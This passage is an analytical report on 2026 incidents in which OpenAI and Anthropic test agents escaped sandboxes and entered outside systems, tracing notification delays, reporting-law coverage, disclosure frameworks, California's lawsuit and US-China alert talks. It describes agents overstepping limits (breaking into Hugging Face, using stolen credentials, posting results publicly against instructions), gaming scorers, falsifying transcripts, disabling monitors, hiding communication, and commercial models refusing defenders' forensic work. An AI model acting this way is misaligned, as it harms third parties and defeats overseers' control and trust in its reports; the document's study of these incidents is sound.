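The two agencies could issue new guidance without Congress. They are already revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. But guidance only governs how the agencies use their discretion. Mondaq points out that private plaintiffs could still sue, although courts may find the agencies' views persuasive. A cautious company lawyer might therefore approve a warning about a jailbreak but advise against any discussion of launch dates.

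## How quickly did news of the 2026 incidents reach those who could act?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered or wrote to the systems of organisations that had no part in the companies' work. The most serious case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. The dates in these cases show how long news took to pass through the six steps from event to reaction, and at which steps it stalled.

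A dash in the table means that the accounts cited in this section give no date.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | German wiki | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 9–13 July | 18 June | 24 May–22 June, or 11 May–2 July | From April |
| First sign inside the developer | Late May, in earlier training runs | August | By 21 June, judging by visits from OpenAI's network | 23–30 July |
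| Recognition | 20 July | August | OpenAI treated it as a research matter | 23–30 July |
| Notice to the affected party | 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack | 10 September | —; a moderator noticed in June | — |
| Notice to a government | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September | OpenAI reported to the European Commission; date withheld | — |
| Public disclosure | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | By mid-October | 4 September | 30 July |
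| Who revealed it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI, to the government | Outside researchers | Anthropic |
| Lag | 9 days from the production break-in to OpenAI's notice | 84 days to the government | 103 or 116 days to the public | 91 to 120 days to the public |

### What OpenAI saw before July

OpenAI uses a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have no internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that stores and supplies software packages. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gives a dated record of how agents misused Artifactory, first to leave one another messages and then to get online.

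The first message appeared on the agents' message board on 12 May, during a training run, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

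The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, took it offline and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out on 8 July.

OpenAI had therefore detected the problem three times in six weeks, but it failed at the second step in the chain, recognition. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the technical report, that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to the leaders" who handled the July response. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the 27 June responders had understood its purpose. OpenAI's staff needed to warn one another before the company could warn anyone else, and they did not.

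It is unclear how much an earlier reaction would have helped. The June alert came 14 days before agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers, but stopping that run might not have prevented the attack. The agents in July used a different flaw, and agents had access to the message board and the internet while OpenAI was training the model that did most of the damage. Someone had to notice the pattern, because fixing each flaw wasn't enough. OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about this, conceding in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the post that they "should have".

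OpenAI also estimates that the monitors it now uses, which check a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from this incident.

The attack moved so fast that a day's difference in warning would have mattered. On 10 July at 09:41 UTC, an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials found in a public dataset. About 30 hours later, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials if it had received them in those first 30 hours. OpenAI's new rules are closer to this timescale. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within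 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Hugging Face could also have been warned much earlier. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on its platform and relay internet traffic through it. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack, but knowing about it would have given Hugging Face a reason to look for exposed credentials.

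(OpenAI's record also has two starting points. The text of the technical report begins with an agent writing a file to Artifactory on 8 May, while the table of events gives 20 April as the first known case. The difference doesn't affect the lags above, since OpenAI reports no internal sighting before late May.)

OpenAI did send one warning quickly. On 6 July, the day after it opened a security incident, it told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator access. Software companies have long-standing customs for reporting flaws in one another's products, so OpenAI's staff knew whom to tell and what to say. They had no such custom for reporting what the agents had done with the flaw.

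### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected an attack by autonomous agents earlier that week and informed law enforcement. It also advises users to replace their access tokens. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a timeline that the company released later. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, the last of them after the security team had cut network access. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July, so the actions of the first two days were probably preparation.

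Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. It thought they might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards broken, or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Not knowing made little difference to containment, but Hugging Face was also struggling with the forensic work because commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. Once OpenAI had identified itself, it gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted defenders, help that could have come days earlier.

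On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The alert that set off OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July and concerned its own network, which agents were also attacking. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials because the attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Its timeline agrees with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was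 contained and the FBI had been alerted.

OpenAI shared the news quickly once it made the connection, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in at the production servers, and for almost all of that time no one at OpenAI knew what had happened.

For five days, from 16 to 21 July, the public knew about the attack but not its source, and a government could easily have reacted to the wrong cause. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), from 20 July, mentions that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Axios doesn't attribute the idea to the attack. But anyone who used the attack to argue for a ban would have been blaming open-source models for the actions of agents from a company with closed models. Hugging Face had used open-source models to investigate the attack.

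OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described one of the two models involved as a "pre-release" model. A week later, it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The same update disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners. Some affected parties may therefore have learned of their involvement after newspapers learned of the main attack.

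On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives at other companies were demanding more details of how the attack had happened, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI presented some of them at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after it had first admitted its role.

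### What outside investigators found

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

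They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

On 21 July, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In their most useful correction, Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would also check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way. A laboratory that read only OpenAI's account might look for agents stealing answers and overlook agents trying to learn how they are scored.

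The investigators also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. All the cases the investigators saw were small. But developers search transcripts to learn whether their agents have misbehaved, so larger falsifications could keep news of an incident from reaching even the developer.

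Accounts differ slightly on the period investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July, but that nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Either way, it excluded the May sightings and OpenAI's own response. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did in July, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why earlier warnings failed to reach the right people.

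The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledged considering whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had influenced some of their drafting decisions.

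### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files, some of them not public, on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

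OpenAI identified the access at some point in August, so detection took between 44 and 74 days and disclosure took another 10 to 40. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, which partly excuses the slow detection. The delay in disclosure is harder to defend, and Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI should have been much faster.

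The fourth step, receipt, was also a problem because OpenAI e-mailed its warning to a public mailbox, much as the developer in the payroll example wrote to a general support address. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had notified his government.

OpenAI contacts an organisation once it is confident that it has identified an incident. Lehane's reason for waiting was that some recipients want a thorough analysis first, though he said others want to know immediately. This is the same trade-off between false alarms and delay as in the lag model, but it is less severe for a private warning to one affected party, because the developer can explain what it suspects and how sure it is. OpenAI had already given such a warning in July, when it told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. It published preliminary findings a day later and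 corrected them afterwards. In that case, however, OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face anyway to get the credentials cancelled.

### Activity in plain sight

Sometimes outsiders could see what the agents produced but didn't know what it meant. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents began using DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, as a message board. They used it to pass one another answers and links during timed web-search exercises. Some also shared ways to escape their sandboxes.

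The two published accounts give different figures, although both rely on the same four researchers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, with the first successful post on 24 May. ABC Color reports 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's earlier start date might reflect failed attempts, and a "post" may not be the same as an "edit", but neither outlet explains the difference.

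A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. The agents responded by creating backup pages. As a lone volunteer, the moderator could do little else without help from whoever was running the agents. The agents chose names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which suggested a company but weren't proof of who was running them.

On 21 June, the wiki received visits from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the browsing resembled a person's. SiliconANGLE reported that the editing stopped the next day. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI had found and stopped the activity, although by ABC Color's end date, some of it continued into July. Six days after the visit, OpenAI's on-call staff discovered agents using a message board inside the company and let the run continue. They might have decided differently if they had known that other agents had just been using a public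 wiki for the same purpose.

OpenAI didn't disclose the episode. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on 4 September, 75 days after the visit from OpenAI's network. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged its silence and explained that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be covered in publications such as system cards, and that the wiki seemed to be another example of behaviour it had already documented. Staff saw the event but misclassified it as one that didn't call for a warning. Readers of a system card can learn that agents tend to find unauthorised ways to communicate, but a wiki's owner won't learn from it that agents are doing so on his site.

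The researchers could reconstruct this case because the wiki keeps a public record of its edits. Most affected systems don't, so outsiders are unlikely to uncover many incidents this way. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but declined to say when.

In another incident, outsiders saw a model's results without knowing how they came to be published. OpenAI was testing a model designed to work alone for long periods, and asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model, which was also the goal of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat. Instead, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI soon withdrew the posting, but other contestants had already seen the method and built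 on it, as did an Anthropic model that another company was testing. In Lindblom's terms, they were adjusting to OpenAI's result, but the safety problem that led to its publication was more important news.

OpenAI paused internal use of this model after several such incidents, added safeguards and then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described all this on 20 July, several weeks after access had resumed. Other laboratories could learn from the account, but they had no chance to react while the model was paused.

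### How one disclosure uncovered three breaches

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement is the clearest example of mutual adjustment in 2026. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. Anthropic says it did so "in response to this incident" and looked for the same problem, a model reaching the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed.

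Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems. It published the results on 30 July, a week after it began looking.

All three incidents happened during tests run with an outside partner, Irregular, in which the models had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated target. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, without needing unknown flaws like those OpenAI's agents had exploited.

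The State of AI dates the earliest incidents to April, so news of them took between 91 and 120 days to reach the public. Anthropic didn't know about them for nearly all of that time. Better logging would have made no difference, because Anthropic already had the records it needed. It hadn't searched them for this problem because it believed that the tests had no internet access, and it had no reason to doubt that until it heard a competitor's bad news.

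GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that none of the three affected organisations detected the intrusions at the time, whereas The State of AI reports that two of the three hadn't noticed them. Both could be right if the third organisation found out later.

OpenAI's notice of 21 July was short, parts of it turned out to be misleading, and the full technical report was still five weeks away. But once Anthropic knew that a supposedly isolated test had reached a third party's servers, it could check the records of its own tests without a complete account of how the agents had escaped.

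Anthropic halted cyber evaluations in response to the breaches it had found. OpenAI's disclosure contributed only indirectly, by prompting the search. But if OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might well have continued to run tests with the same mistaken assumption about internet access, and its models might have entered other systems.

### What else changed, and why

OpenAI took stronger measures than Anthropic. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for deployment. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

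The attack clearly contributed to these decisions, but OpenAI also attributes its stronger safeguards to the capabilities of Astra, a model it was preparing to release. The pauses don't show that public disclosure works, because OpenAI would have known about the attack even if it had told no one. Publicity may have made it harder to resume quickly, but OpenAI's account gives no way to measure that.

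The European Union acted partly in response to the incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked both companies for detailed information about the incidents because the Commission considered what they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission's wider round of questions in August is weaker evidence of a response to the incidents, because it had only just gained the power to demand answers and would probably have sent many of those requests even if no agent had escaped. Australia and Singapore explicitly linked their calls for faster notice to the Medicare case.

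METR also responded within days of the July disclosures, urging AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' investigations. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the cases with known dates are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. Because those cases were all eventually disclosed, the average lag across all incidents, including unreported ones, must be longer.

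Timing is the only evidence connecting some later events to the incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held talks on a standards body after a summer in which two of them had admitted to break-ins by their agents. The incidents may have prompted the talks, but more capable models or the lack of federal oversight could also have done so.

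## Did the reporting rules cover those incidents?

Only the Hugging Face attack was fairly clearly reportable, and only in the European Union. California's duty to report depends mostly on death or injury, and nobody has reported either from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, opened files on Australia's Medicare portal and filled a German wiki with messages. The EU's duty is broader, but its threshold is vague and it may not apply to models that a company is still testing. OpenAI therefore had to judge for itself whether several of the incidents were reportable.

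### Why SB 53 missed most of them

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The agents took credentials from Hugging Face and gained control of servers there, but no account of the attack describes stolen frontier weights or injuries.

Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so the conduct fits, but the attack was too small to qualify. It would have had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

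Developers must also report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so this rule didn't require a report.

The last category is deception. A developer must report a frontier model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting these conditions. Outside investigators found that agents had falsified some of the records of their own commands. The agents were working on an exercise that tests whether models can exploit software flaws, not whether they deceive their developer, so OpenAI couldn't easily rely on the exception for tests designed to provoke deception.

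The dispute would be about catastrophic risk. California could argue that agents able to take over a company's servers without human direction could do the same to a hospital or a power company. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications the investigators saw were all small, and that under the law the deception must demonstrate the risk, rather than the hacking. Both arguments seem reasonable. If California's is right, the 15 days probably ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, to 4 August. A report filed on time could still have arrived two weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's role.

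The other two cases are easier to judge. The agent on the Medicare portal opened non-public files, but no account suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The agents on the wiki shared answers and ways to escape their sandboxes, which could count as getting around OpenAI's controls. However, they did so on pages anyone could read, and cheating in a web-search exercise is weak evidence of a higher risk of mass casualties. The escape methods are a stronger reason to require a report, but probably not a sufficient one.

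A more recent discovery may fit the deception clause better than any of these. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened during that use, not in a test of whether they would do it. But switching off a monitor isn't necessarily deceptive, and OpenAI would still have to decide that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

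New York's law, which covers the same four kinds of event, would have given the same results if it had been in force.

The public can't check whether OpenAI sent California a report about any of these cases, because the reports are confidential.

### The EU's exemption for testing

The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which depends on the kind of harm done, doesn't clearly cover the Hugging Face attack either. But the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, and taking over another company's servers is surely one. OpenAI had to report within five days of learning that its models were involved, so its first report was due by 25 July. A company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, could argue that it had to report a similar attack only if the damage to property was serious.

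*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market.

The attack took place during an internal evaluation of two models. Only one of them was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI couldn't easily claim the exemption for the model that was already available. But MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI has said the unreleased research model was the main driver of the break-in. If OpenAI had evaluated that model alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act didn't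 apply.

There are two good objections to reading the exemption so broadly. First, such a reading makes sense only while a test's effects stay inside the laboratory. An agent that enters the servers of a company doing business in Europe affects the EU market whether or not its own model is on sale there. Second, Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them.

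Article 2 also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so the exclusion may not cover an agent that was supposed to stay in a sandbox. The EU's courts have not yet settled how far the exemption goes.

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their incidents without waiting for an answer on whether the reporting rules covered them. This approach works only for incidents the office has already heard about.

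### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

The AI Office might not have heard from OpenAI about the case of RubyGems, an online registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about exploiting flaws.

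A Commission spokesman confirmed that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. There was nothing to report if OpenAI's account is right, but the researchers' account implies at least an attempted attack, and it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts as a serious breach. The time limit for reporting would have started only when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, not in May.

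Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki case. A Commission spokesman reportedly said it had, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. Unless OpenAI filed one after that date, one of these accounts must be wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly.

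| Incident | SB 53: death, injury or catastrophic harm | SB 53: deception of the developer | EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Reported to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Arguable | Yes, unless the testing exemption applies | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | No sign of it | Arguable | Not public |
| German wiki | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | No | No sign of it | Unclear | No formal report by 18 September |

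Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents narrowly, since the only incident it clearly reported is also the most serious one known. That is plausible, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it. OpenAI's handling of a serious incident that nobody else has noticed would be a better test of how it interprets the duty.

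### OpenAI's own disclosure rules

OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki partly by saying it wasn't a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It then promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach, and published them on 16 September.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is voluntary and covers much more than either law. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Behaviour can meet this definition even if nobody is hurt and the model doesn't enter anyone's system.

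Any employee can flag a possible case. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation. Investigators then establish what happened, what remains unknown, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether to tell the public. Each case goes into one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure need little further work, and OpenAI aims to publish them within six business days.
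- Cases that need a minor investigation have a target of 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation have no fixed timetable. They may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI has said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the last group, which is meant particularly for cases involving third parties. The Medicare, wiki and RubyGems cases also involved third parties. The incidents that outsiders most need to hear about are therefore the most likely to have no deadline.

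OpenAI has a fair reason to take longer over complicated cases, since its first account of the Hugging Face attack contained mistakes. But a first warning can come before the full explanation. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the EU's rules, a provider that lacks some of the required facts must say so and report what it knows. OpenAI could do the same for its slowest track, since even its short notice of 21 July was enough to prompt Anthropic's search.

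The framework also lets OpenAI decide whether to publish, and the company concedes that the criteria need to become more objective. It plans to develop them with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI is still working on a way to report such incidents to the US government. For now, the framework mainly informs the public, and rival laboratories get the same information as everyone else.

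OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In October 2025, a model was being tested on its citations. When it couldn't find the information it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that file. In April 2026, several agents were supposed to complete a workbook together using only local files. When they had trouble sharing files, one agent put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. In another case, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating.

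The citation case took about 11 months to reach the public, and the workbook case about five. Both look simple enough for one of the faster tracks, so the targets could be a real improvement if OpenAI meets them. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual instances and aren't evidence of frequency. Another laboratory can look for the same behaviour in its own models, but it can't tell from the reports whether to expect it once in a hundred runs or once in a million.

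On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of third parties as part of a wider review of what its models had done on the internet. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model may have bypassed security controls or made an online service less available, or if misaligned behaviour negatively affected the organisation's website or service. This last category includes "agent spam", meaning posts that alter a site and leave its owner to clean up. Under this test, the owner of the German wiki should get a notice, although neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires one.

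Some of the websites belonged to governments, universities and public agencies. OpenAI generally withholds their names to protect organisations that may still have weaknesses to fix, but lets them go public themselves. It did describe the main kinds of activity, such as using login credentials left exposed, so others can check for the same weakness.

### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. Attorneys general elsewhere also pressed for answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI released an experimental model in July. OpenAI maintains that the model was a research prototype it never intended to release, so the officials seem to have misunderstood a basic fact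 about the case.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the two legal grounds for the suit.

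California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation. Attorney General Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was injured, which makes this law better suited to the 2026 incidents than SB 53's reporting duty.

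The second ground is public nuisance, which requires an effect on a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs any benefit to society. This ground may be harder to prove, because much of that harm has not happened. The state will have to persuade the court that the danger itself affected the public.

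In its complaint, California seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The court could count the violations differently, but the other remedies probably matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would also force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

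OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has described them as cyber incidents. But IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. For example, an agent that leaves its sandbox to download a public file is out of control but hasn't attacked anyone. Outsiders can't tell how many of the cases resemble the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI or the state describes each one.

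California says it can't tell either. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that these gave only high-level descriptions of selected incidents.

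OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned activity, citing its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. He also said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

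Anthropic's three breaches support Pusateri's point that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, but they don't refute the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. His point about transparency is stronger for the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI has documented best, than for the others among the 80. OpenAI could have published a lot about that attack and still told the state very little about the rest.

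No court has ruled on the allegation that OpenAI broke the law. In his newsletter later that week, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal records and question staff under oath. Other laboratories and the public would learn what those records contain only if the parties filed them publicly or used them at trial, which could take years.

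## How do governments warn one another?

California may need years of litigation to find out what OpenAI's agents did. A foreign government whose systems an agent has entered is in an even weaker position. It usually has no power to search an American company's records, so it depends on a warning from the developer or the developer's own government.

### What a government must know before it can warn another

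A government can't pass on what its developers haven't told it. Sending a warning through two governments also adds at least two steps to the six between an event and a reaction. The first government has to recognise that the event matters abroad, and the second has to find the organisation at risk. If each step works 90% of the time, adding two steps lowers the chance that they all work from 53% to 43%.

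No federal law requires American developers to report incidents, so the White House could promise another country prompt warnings and then have no reports to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster, that the United States and China would both first need domestic systems for reporting serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

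Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An American agent that quietly copied files from a Chinese health portal would therefore count under Triolo's criterion but not under Chan's. If Washington used Triolo's criterion and Beijing used Chan's, Washington would report such cases but receive no similar reports from Beijing, and might conclude that Beijing was hiding them.

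If governments share a threshold for reporting incidents, the absence of a report is also informative. Suppose an agent running on a Chinese model disrupts an American port, and US officials consider an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They believe that China would report 80% of such accidents and would never report an attack. If they receive no report, they should raise the probability of an attack to 83%. But if Chinese developers tell their government so little that it could report only 20% of accidents, the probability should be 56%. (The percentages are invented.) Officials who overestimate how many accidents another government would report could therefore mistake an accident for an attack, which is a good reason to set up domestic reporting first.

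### What Washington and Beijing announced

The United States and China agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI, and held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. On 20 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how the system would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

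Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for incidents. (Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which promised the next exchange by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives nearly the same terms from the Chinese side, with the older name for the technology. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

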